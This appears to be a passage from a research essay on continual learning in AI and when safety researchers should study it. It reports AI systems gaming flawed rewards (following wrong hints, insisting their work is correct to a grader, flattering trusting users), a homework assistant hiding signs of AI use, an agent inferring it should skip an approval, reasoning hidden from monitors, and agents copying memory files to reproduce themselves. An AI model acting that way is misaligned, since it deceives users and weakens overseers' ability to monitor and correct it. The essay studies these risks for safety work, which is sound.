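The written comments are useful regardless of the sample. One respondent warned that continual learning might be closer than the series assumed, because AI agents working inside companies may already share a lot through code and skill files. Another suggested that developers had held back because they can't control what users write, and so can't control what the model would learn from it.

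### Would companies fix drift anyway?

The second of these comments points to an objection. Companies need their products to behave predictably, so they have a strong commercial reason to solve drift themselves. If they will spend far more on it than any outside funder, the work isn't neglected.

This argument is persuasive for forgotten skills. A customer whose assistant can no longer query the company database will notice within a day, complain, and perhaps switch to a competitor. Machine-learning researchers have also studied catastrophic forgetting for decades, so an alignment researcher who joined them would probably add little.

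Slow changes in values are different, because the customer may not notice them or may even like them. Suppose one conversation in ten involves a common task, and the assistant's success rate on it falls from 95% to 85%. The decline spoils one conversation in 100. Now suppose one conversation in 10,000 includes a dangerous request, and the refusal rate for these requests also falls by ten points. This changes only one conversation in 100,000, and it may produce no complaints because the users affected got what they asked for.

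Composer's invalid tool calls and excessive questions made it a worse programmer, and Cursor quickly corrected them. But a company that looked only at user satisfaction would have seen nothing to correct in the homework assistant that learned to hide signs of AI use.

Some failures of values do hurt sales. Customers would object to an agent that deleted their files or leaked their data, and OpenAI held back a model partly because it didn't stay reliably within what users had authorized. Banks and hospitals may also run their own tests before they buy. Companies therefore have a strong commercial incentive to prevent harms that fall on the customer and show up quickly, but a weak one to prevent flattery, harm to third parties, or a change that matters only once the system has more power.

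The incentive could make the remaining problem worse. If companies now avoid weight-based learning because it makes products unreliable, fixing the visible failures would remove that obstacle while leaving the less visible failures in place. Outside researchers can add most by measuring changes that customers wouldn't report, such as a gradual loss of honesty.

### Safety teams will see the designs first

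Another reply is that safety teams inside AI companies should do this work. They will see the actual update rule, memories and first failures, perhaps months before anyone outside. An outsider who works from a guess about the design during those months could duplicate work that an insider would do better in a few weeks.

This reply is convincing for work that depends on the details of a design, such as a defence for one update rule. Insiders may also have started already, in which case the subject is less neglected than the public count suggests.

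Arb Research puts safety staff at under 5% of employees at each of five large AI companies, and those staff already have current models to test. If a company decides to release a continual learner within a few months, its safety team may have no time to invent a new kind of evaluation. The team could use a method that outsiders had already published, provided it worked with more than one design. Sandboxes for studying trajectories meet that condition, and so does character training that survives later learning.

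Companies also have an interest in concluding that their own products are safe. Outside evaluators can check that conclusion only if they know how to test a system that changes, and they can start learning this now by testing agents that keep notes.

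## Could early work change which kind of continual learning is adopted?

Early work could probably help keep readable memories the usual way for AI systems to learn, but it is unlikely to stop developers from adopting an opaque method that is much better or cheaper. Researchers use the term "differential development" for advancing a safer technology so that developers adopt it instead of a more dangerous one. This approach gives safety researchers a reason to start early that depends less on predicting the eventual design, because they would be trying to influence it. A similar effort to keep models' written reasoning readable has had mixed results.

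### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge described the timing problem of controlling a new technology in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. Edge's *The Collingridge Dilemma* quotes him on the early stage: "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen." In his account, by the time the harm is obvious, change is slow and expensive.

*Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) describes Collingridge's example of the car. In 1908, designers could still alter the car without much trouble, but nobody could foresee the air pollution it would cause. By the time the pollution was obvious, other technologies had come to depend on the car, so changing it meant changing many of them too.

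Collingridge didn't expect better forecasting to solve this, and instead advised people to make decisions whose mistakes can be found quickly and corrected easily. Genus and Stirling report in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* that he also recommended keeping several options open, and thought that knowledge about a class of similar decisions might be enough to avoid big mistakes. For example, we can tell that a company can delete a bad note more easily than it can remove a bad lesson from a network's weights, even if we don't know what an assistant will learn.

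Croy objects that this advice depends on the forecasts Collingridge rejected. Making a technology easy to correct costs money, and nobody can decide how much to spend without some idea of how serious the mistakes will be. Croy recommends, more modestly, that at least some of the options under development be easy to correct.

The objection has less force for continual learning, because researchers can already measure part of what is lost by choosing one kind over another. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, using notes instead of weight updates took a few extra sessions when users shared a model and made almost no difference when they didn't. This evidence is limited, but nobody had anything comparable for cars in 1908.

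### Why readable memories might stay

Subramani and colleagues argue that developers' long-term choice between text and weights may depend on which they adopt first. If agents with readable memories become good enough to handle tasks lasting months, developers will build software designed for text memories, find ways for groups of agents to share them, and read them to find out why an agent went wrong. They would lose some of this if they switched to weight-based learning. Text memories are also easy to transfer to a new model, whereas weight changes made for the old model may be useless in its successor.

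A company should switch from readable memory to weight-based learning only if the extra benefit, over the time it expects to use the new system, exceeds the cost of switching. Suppose replacing its tools would cost $2 million and weight-based learning would bring in an extra $500,000 a year. The company would need four years to recover its money, which is a long time in AI. If the extra benefit were $4 million a year, it would need only six months. Path dependence can therefore keep companies using readable memory if weight-based learning is slightly better, but not if it is far better.

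Switching might also be easier than this, because a company can add weight updates while keeping its notes. Subramani and colleagues expect a mixture of the two, since some lessons are more efficient to store as text and others as weights. They want researchers to develop methods for storing a larger share efficiently as text.

Storing memories as text is only part of what makes them readable. People may also want to know how the agent found a memory, whether they can detach it from the model, and whether the agent has to reason about it in words before acting on it. A design could store every lesson in plain English and still let the agent act on those lessons without reasoning about them in words.

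### The appeal to keep reasoning readable

Subramani and colleagues compare readable memory with chain of thought, the written reasoning that monitors read. They argue that readable reasoning is useful for both business and safety, so an opaque alternative now needs a larger advantage to replace it.

In July 2025, about 40 researchers from organizations including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic published an appeal to protect this readability. According to TNW's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026), they mainly asked developers to create standard tests of how well a model's reasoning can reveal what it is doing, publish the results in system cards, and consider them when deciding what to train and release.

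Developers have made progress on the first two. OpenAI introduced a set of tests in December 2025, and in April 2026 it released data and code from this work and added results to older models' system cards. A speaker in the talk *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety* noted that system cards from Anthropic and Google DeepMind had begun to discuss the subject too. Korbak and Carroll explain that OpenAI has also committed not to train its frontier models' written reasoning directly, because such training could make the reasoning less informative. OpenAI has disclosed that it accidentally broke this commitment in some training runs.

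The third request came under pressure in September 2026. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model could make future...*, reports that OpenAI used a technique called recurrent depth in part of its Astra model. The model passes its internal activity through the same block of layers several times before writing anything, so some of its reasoning never appears as text. Studies have found that models built this way can match ordinary ones with 50% to 90% less computing power. OpenAI's researchers said they had limited the technique to keep the reasoning legible. Several safety experts were less worried about Astra itself than about other companies copying the technique and taking it further.

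Micah Carroll, who works on preparedness at OpenAI, called the new model "an important decrease in monitorability", according to The Stack. But the change in architecture may not be the main reason for the decline. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist and one of the people behind the 2025 appeal, gives three other reasons: models now mix their reasoning with messages and tool use that developers have to supervise, they have become better at manipulating their own reasoning, and better pretraining lets them do more without writing anything down.

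Later OpenAI research supports much of this. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that better base models and some changes in architecture improve models' ability to reason without written steps, and that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can give models more control over what they write. Both abilities are imperfect measures of how easy a model is to monitor, but the researchers expect monitoring to get harder as models become more intelligent.

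The Astra case gives the path-dependence argument some support. OpenAI says it used an efficient technique less than it could have, to keep the reasoning readable. But the appeal didn't stop it from using the technique, and readability was declining for other reasons. The same could happen to notes. A capable model might read "this customer dislikes delays" and infer, without writing anything, that it should skip an approval. The note would be legible but wouldn't explain what the model did.

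Notes may still be harder to replace than written reasoning. Pachocki says OpenAI hid the raw reasoning of its first reasoning model from users to protect it from pressure to look acceptable. That also meant customers couldn't build tools around it. But customers can already read, edit and share their assistants' notes, so a developer that replaced the notes with something opaque would disrupt its customers' work as well as its own monitoring.

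### Prompt optimization

A system can learn from rewards without changing its weights if it writes the lessons into its instructions. This is called prompt optimization. In 2026, Biddulph and Carroll used it to find out whether people could read, and then remove, the bad habits that a flawed reward teaches. Their method was GEPA, which works roughly as follows:

1. A model attempts many tasks using a starting set of instructions.
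2. A reward function scores each attempt.
3. A second model reads the attempts and their scores, then proposes better instructions.
4. GEPA keeps the instructions that score best and repeats the process.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the same scores would adjust the model's weights.

Biddulph and Carroll deliberately used rewards that a model could exploit. In one setting, half of the multiple-choice questions came with a hint pointing to a wrong answer, and the model earned rewards for following it. In another, the model built chains of related words and then criticized its own work. An automated grader read the criticism, so the model scored higher if it insisted its work was correct.

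The third setting had simulated users with false or speculative beliefs, such as that their tiles were tracking them. The model earned rewards for agreeing with users who had previously trusted AI advice without question, and for correcting users who tended to check it. The optimized instructions explicitly told the model to look through the user's history, confirm the suspicions of trusting users, and debunk those of sceptical ones. The reasoning of models trained by reinforcement learning very rarely included any mention of treating the two groups differently.

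In all three settings, instructions that caused frequent cheating usually described the cheating. Models that cheated at similar rates after reinforcement learning mentioned it less consistently. When the researchers removed these descriptions from the instructions, the models generally cheated less and did better at what the researchers wanted, while keeping legitimate improvements. If Cursor had taught Composer through instructions, the habit of making invalid tool calls might have appeared as a sentence that an engineer could delete.

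The main shortfall was that in two of the three settings, no set of instructions earned as much reward as reinforcement learning. But Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2026) argue in *GEPA* that the method can outperform reinforcement learning, so which does better seems to depend on the task. Biddulph and Carroll partly closed the gap by showing the GEPA method examples from a model that had already learned the task through reinforcement learning.

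Readable instructions can also be misleading. In the setting with hints, telling the model that it was dealing with a grading script made it more likely to copy an answer from a fake script, although the instruction didn't mention cheating. If a model already cheats without encouragement, the optimized instructions may never mention cheating.

These experiments were run before deployment, so they are evidence about readable learning in general rather than about continual learning. But a deployed system could run the same procedure on feedback from its users. Subramani and colleagues suggest putting the updates that matter most for safety in the prompt and the rest in the weights, because a single prompt probably can't hold every useful strategy.

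It may be hard to tell in advance which updates matter for safety. The customer service agent's lesson about refunds, for example, would have looked like an ordinary business matter. A developer could instead write all lessons as text, check them all, and train only the approved ones into the weights. This would save space in the context window, but the developer could no longer remove a lesson just by deleting a sentence.

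### The risk of speeding up capabilities

A project that makes readable memories good enough for developers to adopt instead of other methods also makes AI systems better at learning. Subramani and colleagues give two earlier examples of this trade-off. Learning from human preferences made language models steerable enough for the public to use, and OpenAI's o1 established the practice of reasoning at length in readable text. Both were probably better than many of the alternatives, but they probably also accelerated progress towards dangerous capabilities. Subramani and colleagues find it difficult to say whether the benefit outweighed the harm. Pachocki similarly describes progress on alignment and monitoring as "very intertwined with general AI progress."

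The trade-off can be written as a simple inequality. Let p be the amount by which a project reduces the chance that developers adopt an opaque design, H the extra harm expected from that design, and C the harm from bringing continual learning forward. The project is worthwhile if

p × H > C.

Suppose a project reduces the chance by 5 percentage points and H is 100 units, for a benefit of 5 units. Suppose it also brings continual learning forward by three months. The project does more good than harm if each lost month of preparation does 1 unit of harm (3 in total), but not if each does 2 (6 in total). Nobody can estimate these quantities precisely enough to tell the two cases apart, which may be why the respondents to Subramani and colleagues' survey were mostly sceptical of such projects.

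### If one design would win anyway

Trying to influence which kind of continual learning companies adopt is useful only if the outcome is still open. If weight-based learning works much better, companies may adopt it whatever safety researchers do. Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning* reports that the start-up Engram is already trying to put a team's knowledge directly into a model's weights, and calls the idea contrarian.

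Developers might also adopt readable memory without anyone promoting it, if notes and long contexts turn out to be enough. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* compares this possibility to how engineers built aeroplanes without learning to flap wings. Early work to promote readable memory would then add little and might still speed up AI.

Neither approach was best on every task in *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning*, so the choice between them currently looks fairly open. A modest improvement to text-based methods could therefore affect what some developers choose, at least for kinds of lesson where the two perform about equally well.

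### Files that are easy to copy

Readable memory has its own safety drawback, because an agent with an unwanted goal could reproduce itself by copying its files. A 25-kilobyte memory index is about 640,000 times smaller than the weights of a 16-gigabyte model. The files might also work with many different models, whereas weight changes normally fit only the model they came from.

*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* acknowledges that text may be more dangerous than weights in this respect, but it is more concerned about values spreading through an opaque memory that many instances share, because people would have trouble noticing it. With text, people can at least search for suspicious files if they have access to the computers where the instances are running.

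### When such a project is justified

Subramani and colleagues say researchers doing this kind of work should have a principled view of how to trade safety against capabilities, and should be able to explain clearly why their project won't speed up AI overall or why the acceleration would be worth it.

Some projects meet these conditions more easily than others. Researchers can try to persuade developers to keep memories readable and updates reversible, and they don't need to invent a better learning method to do so. They could also create a benchmark that measures how readable a system's memory is, which would give developers a score to improve or at least maintain. Developers might then compete over small differences in the score, when the important difference is between memory stored as text and memory stored in opaque weights.

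Improving a prompt optimizer until it matches reinforcement learning is harder to justify. A better optimizer might persuade developers to store what agents learn as text, but anyone could use it to build more capable agents. Researchers would need evidence that developers were otherwise likely to choose an opaque method, and that a better optimizer would change their minds.

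## How should starting now be weighed against waiting?

A safety researcher who waits will know more about which systems to study, but may have too little time left to study them. In a simple model, a year of research on continual learning is worth more than a year on static models if developers are at least somewhat more likely than not to adopt continual learning, but this result depends heavily on inputs that nobody knows well. The strongest reason to wait is that AI may soon do much of the research, though this matters more for some projects than for others.

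### Better aim or an earlier start

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), the philosopher Toby Ord argues that the further away a danger is, the harder it is to tell what form it will take and how to reduce it. People who start early may pick the wrong danger or do work that others would have done anyway. Ord thought specific research done in 2014 could quite plausibly be worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later.

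Ord also gives four reasons to do some work early:

- A change of direction does more good the sooner it happens.
- People who gain skills or influence early have longer to use them.
- Early work can attract more workers. Ord suggests that an hour spent building a movement could produce a hundred hours of later work.
- Some work has to happen in sequence, just as builders can't start a skyscraper's second floor before the first.

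Ord is least certain about the last reason, since examples from business suggested a lead time of a couple of years at most. That would still matter for continual learning. Evaluators can't check a method for forecasting drift until they have records of how systems drifted, and developers are unlikely to adopt the method before someone has checked it. A study that follows an office assistant through six months of real use also takes six months, however many people work on it.

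Ord would usually postpone research as specific as a defence for one update rule. But he accepts that some specialist research should come early if it shows others what to work on. The untried experiment on repeated character training could do this. If a little character training with every update kept a model's refusals stable, drift might need fewer researchers than it now seems to.

Ord was writing in 2014 about AI that experts expected in 25 to 35 years. Continual learning is partly here already, so its likely designs are easier to foresee than those of advanced AI were then. A growing field also has less time to produce results.

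### Preparing for early adoption

In *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (2015), Owen Cotton-Barratt gives a reason to do specific research soon. If a danger arrives early, only the people working now can help, whereas many people will have had time to work on one that arrives late.

Cotton-Barratt assumes the same logarithmic diminishing returns that make small fields attractive, but counts all the work that people will do before they need the solution. Suppose researchers would do 20 years of combined work before frontier systems adopt continual learning if adoption comes early, and 200 if it comes late. An extra year of work would be worth ten times as much in the early case, which could justify preparing for early adoption even if it were five times less likely than late adoption.

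Cotton-Barratt compared work on AI that arrives within 20 years with work on AI that arrives 20 to 70 years from now. The inputs were median guesses from between five and eight colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. They thought early arrival 0.22 times as likely as late arrival, work on it 1.5 times as well aimed, and the late problem likely to receive ten times as much total work. The value of early-scenario work relative to late-scenario work was therefore

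0.22 × 1.5 × 10 ≈ 3.3.

Cotton-Barratt also built a second model, in which work done today attracts more work later. It replaces the last two numbers with the ratio of past work on the two problems, which was 3, and gives 0.22 × 3 ≈ 0.66. Under this model, the late scenario is about 1.5 times as valuable. Cotton-Barratt designed the two models to err in opposite directions and expected the truth to lie between them.

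The same uncertainty applies to continual learning. If an early paper brings in other researchers, its main value may be the work they do later, so it matters less whether its own results apply to the final design.

Cotton-Barratt also suspects that embarrassment keeps people from preparing for unlikely early scenarios. A researcher might reasonably prepare for a 20% chance that developers adopt weight-based learning next year, but four times out of five the preparation will look foolish afterwards.

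### A break-even model

A researcher choosing between static models and continual learning can compare the two with a simple model. Let a year of work on static models be worth 1 if widely used systems stay static. The other values are measured against that year:

- p is the chance that learning systems arrive.
- t is what the static-model work is worth if they do. It depends on how well methods and findings transfer.
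- a is the applicability of learning-specific work, meaning how much of it fits the systems that arrive. It depends partly on how realistic today's testbeds are.
- m is a multiplier for neglectedness, because an extra researcher usually adds more in a smaller field.
- b is what learning-specific work is worth if systems stay static.

The expected value of the year is then

static-model work: (1 − p) + p × t

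learning-specific work: (1 − p) × b + p × m × a.

If b is below 1 and m × a is no greater than t, static-model work is always at least as good. If m × a is greater than t, learning-specific work is better once

p > (1 − b) / ((1 − b) + (m × a − t)).

This example uses illustrative values, not estimates: b = 0.2, m = 3, a = 0.4 and t = 0.6. Learning-specific work is then worth 3 × 0.4 = 1.2 if learning systems arrive, twice as much as static-model work. The threshold is 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.6), or about 57%. The next table changes one input at a time.

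| Input | Threshold if it is halved | Threshold if it is raised by half |
|---|---|---|
| m × a (1.2) | Never worthwhile | 40% |
| t (0.6) | 47% | 73% |
| b (0.2) | 60% | 54% |

The result depends most on the product m × a. Halving it removes the case for learning-specific work, while halving b barely changes the result. If only a tenth of the work fits the eventual systems, m must exceed 6 for the work to compete at all.

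The right value of p depends on the kind of learning. Storage-based learning is already common, so p is close to 1 and the comparison depends only on whether m × a exceeds t. The illustrative value of m × a, 1.2, exceeds t even if t is as high as 0.9.

The case for studying weight-based learning is less clear. Most respondents to the survey by Subramani and colleagues gave continual learners less than a 50% chance of being widespread within three years, and some probably had weight updates in mind. Those estimates are below the 57% threshold, though a small change in the inputs could reverse the result.

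### What a year's delay would change

Waiting should make research more applicable, because developers will have revealed more about their designs. But those disclosures would also attract other researchers. Suppose that over a year a doubles from 0.4 to 0.8 as the research becomes more applicable, while m halves from 3 to 1.5 as more researchers join. If learning systems arrive, the work is worth 1.2 in either case (0.4 × 3 or 0.8 × 1.5), so the delay gains nothing.

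Waiting also creates a chance q that the work comes too late to be useful, for example because developers have already built their products around a design that is hard to test. The expected value of the delayed work is then 1.2 × (1 − q), which falls to 0.96 if q is 20%.

If other researchers don't move in, m stays at 3 and the delayed work is worth 3 × 0.8 = 2.4. Waiting is then better unless the chance of missing the window is above 50%. If m falls only to 2, that threshold is 25%.

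Growth in AI safety as a whole wouldn't necessarily reduce m, because m compares one field with another. *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that OpenAI's documented work on safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September. If the people doing this work all study static models, continual learning becomes more neglected. But if a leading company announces a product that learns by updating its weights, many of them may switch to continual learning within weeks.

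Funders have another reason to wait, because they can spend the money on static models if learning systems don't arrive. Suppose p is 60% and the delayed work would again be worth 1.2. Funding learning-specific work now has an expected value of 0.80, while holding the grant for a year has an expected value of 1.12 − 0.72q. Waiting is therefore better unless q exceeds 44%.

This calculation favors waiting by assuming that one year is enough to find out whether learning systems are coming, and that research on static models loses no value by starting late. If the delay reduced the value of that research by 30%, the limit on q would fall to 28%. Researchers also can't save a year of their time for later, as a funder can save a grant.

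### When AI can do the research

Waiting looks much better if a year of research will soon achieve several times as much as it does today. If AI assistance makes a later year worth s of today's years, and nothing else changes, waiting is better when s × (1 − q) > 1, where q is the chance of missing the window. With s = 3, waiting is better if q is below two-thirds. *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* describes a common version of this view, in which people will do most of the relevant safety work at "crunch time" and today's work is marginal. The essay grants that this has a certain logic, but suggests that people who say it may be short of ideas.

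OpenAI's figures show how quickly AI help with research is improving. Between March and October 2026, the estimated share of research tasks that its agents completed on their own rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. OpenAI cautions that researchers may also have changed which tasks they delegate, as Infobae reports in *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial...* (2026).

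AI agents also help with some research tasks more than others. OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models. A researcher studying drift could therefore already hand over much of the monitoring of long runs. But building a system like Wang and colleagues', which updates a model while serving it to users, requires the kind of code agents were worst at writing.

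People still supply most of the research ideas. According to Infobae, OpenAI's safety monitoring researchers credited people with every idea they named for two recent models, while some pretraining researchers said they had developed ideas in conversation with an agent. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that agents still struggle to plan experiments and produce reliable results.

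*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, by a team based mainly at Princeton, describes a direct test in which agents got six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing to answer the main questions of two unpublished papers. The original authors reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both. The agents proposed some impressive directions but soon abandoned them based on poor or synthetic data. The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers. The test also came before GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, so newer agents might do better.

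Forecasters expect these limits to disappear soon. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), the November forecast from the group behind *AI 2027*, predicts that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely only on AI researchers than on the world's best human team working without AI. The forecast also gives a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

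Their main evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of AI. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations. The forecasts also changed quickly. Less than three months earlier, the group's most aggressive model had put the chance of an acceleration this large by November below 4%.

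If these forecasts are right, researchers should sort projects by how much they would gain from automation. *Should we just wait for research systems/models to get better?* recommends writing detailed proposals for engineering-heavy projects now and leaving agents to carry them out later. *We should try to automate AI safety work asap* distinguishes automating a process that people have designed from automating research itself, and considers the first possible for many safety tasks today. For continual learning, researchers could now set up automatic tests of every new snapshot, but they would still have to decide which changes in a system's values count as harmful.

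### Lead time shrinks too

AI assistance also speeds up the arrival of the systems that researchers are preparing for. Suppose developers would have adopted weight-based learning in 24 months, but AI doubles the pace of their research, so they adopt it in 12. If AI also doubles the pace of safety research, safety researchers can still do 24 months' worth of work before then. If it speeds up safety research by only 30%, they can do about 16 months' worth.

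METR's doubling refers mainly to scores on capability tests, so it doesn't show that companies will adopt new designs twice as fast. But according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR saw no significant bottlenecks that would stop the acceleration. Ajeya Cotra (2026) calculates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

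Safety research may also get help from AI later than capabilities research does. *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* forecasts that most areas of capabilities research will become ten times faster before safety research does, because success in capabilities research is easier to measure and depends more on engineering than on new insights. The forecast is based on about a week of thought and a model with high uncertainty. Its reasoning is still relevant to continual learning, because gains in programming are easier to measure than a gradual loss of honesty.

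In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith is somewhat comforted that other sciences face similar problems in evaluating AI's work, because companies will try hard to solve them. But if AI progresses rapidly, the solutions could come too late for alignment. He is most optimistic about automating alignment research that people can check through experiments or formal methods.

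Many experiments on continual learning at least partly meet that condition, which makes them good candidates for waiting. An agent could run a thousand simulated sessions, and a person could check the logs and repeat the tests. But AI can't speed up observing real users over six months or persuading a company to keep its systems' memories readable. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* makes a similar point about society's preparations, arguing that some solutions are feasible only if people work on them before AI progress becomes very fast.

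### Assistants that keep learning

Another problem with leaving the work to AI is that the assistants may themselves be continual learners. Coding agents already keep notes, and a research assistant would be more useful if it remembered which experiments had failed.

OpenAI hopes that the AI researcher it plans to build by March 2028 will advance alignment as well as deep learning, according to The Indian Express. But Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* argues that handing over safety work goes well only if the AIs aren't scheming and are sufficiently aligned and effective at the key tasks. A developer might establish that about an assistant on its first day, but the assistant could be different after three months of learning from its work.

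Suppose a research assistant that learns continually reports that learning doesn't weaken a model's honesty. Before relying on that conclusion, people would need to know whether three months of learning had weakened the assistant's own honesty, which is the question they had postponed. They could instead use a static model, reset the assistant's memory every day, or check its work by hand, but each option would lose some of the productivity that made waiting attractive.

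People first need only enough evidence to choose a trustworthy assistant and notice if it changes. That is a much smaller task than solving the whole problem, and a good one to start before the assistants are available.

### Keeping a small group at work

Funders and research organizations can support several subjects. In the later essay *Broad Timelines*, Ord recommends that people who are deeply uncertain about when AI will transform the world jointly plan a portfolio of work. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He says a plan is bad if it fails when AI advances that quickly, or if it has no fallback when progress takes longer.

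The break-even model supports a small standing group over a wide range of forecasts, because m falls as people join. Suppose 15 researchers study continual learning and 150 study static models, and that, apart from the difference in numbers, an extra year on continual learning would be worth 30% as much. Then

m = 0.3 × (150 / 15) = 3,

as in the example above. With the other inputs unchanged, the two kinds of work are equally valuable at the margin when p is 57%. If p rises to 90%, the model recommends moving about nine more people, for a group of 24. If p falls to 40%, the group should shrink to about ten. Even a large change in the forecast therefore justifies moving only a few people.

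A standing group could also do work that must be done in sequence, such as building sandboxes and then checking which tests give early warning. It would keep its code working and retain people who know how to use it. But a group with its own funding may keep finding reasons to continue, so it should have to show regularly that its results would apply to systems people use.

Individual researchers can get some of the same protection by choosing projects that are useful either way. If b is 0.8 instead of 0.2, the threshold in the first example falls from 57% to 25%. Character training that survives later learning probably comes closest, since it ranked as least dependent on any particular design. But such projects may be less neglected, because people who study static models also have reasons to do them.

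### Signals for a larger shift

A funder can also agree in advance on signals that would justify moving more people. Useful signals would be visible from outside a company and tied to a specific response, as in these examples.

| Signal | Response |
|---|---|
| A leading developer confirms that a general-purpose assistant's weights change through use | Fund defences for that update rule |
| A system card describes a shared memory that people can't read | Test whether values spread between instances |
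| A system achieves more than half of the possible improvement on CL-Bench | Run much longer studies of drift |
| Agents complete most well-specified safety experiments unaided | Start the engineering-heavy projects that researchers postponed |

The signal has to be worded precisely. Cursor already updates Composer's weights from use, so a signal that mentioned only "a commercial model" would have been met months ago. CL-Bench scores might also rise because a new model learns better from notes, which would be little evidence about weight updates.

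Signals of adoption can come too late. If one appears three months before a system is in wide use, and a new team needs nine months to find money and staff, the team will start six months after the system is in wide use. Developers might also use continual learners internally for a long time without telling anyone. OpenAI argues that AI companies should have to report publicly on how much AI is speeding up AI development. A similar rule could require them to disclose when a model starts learning from its work, even if the model is only used internally.

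Funders should also agree on signals for cutting back. For example, they could review the standing group after two years and move most of it to other work if long contexts and frequent releases have met customers' needs.
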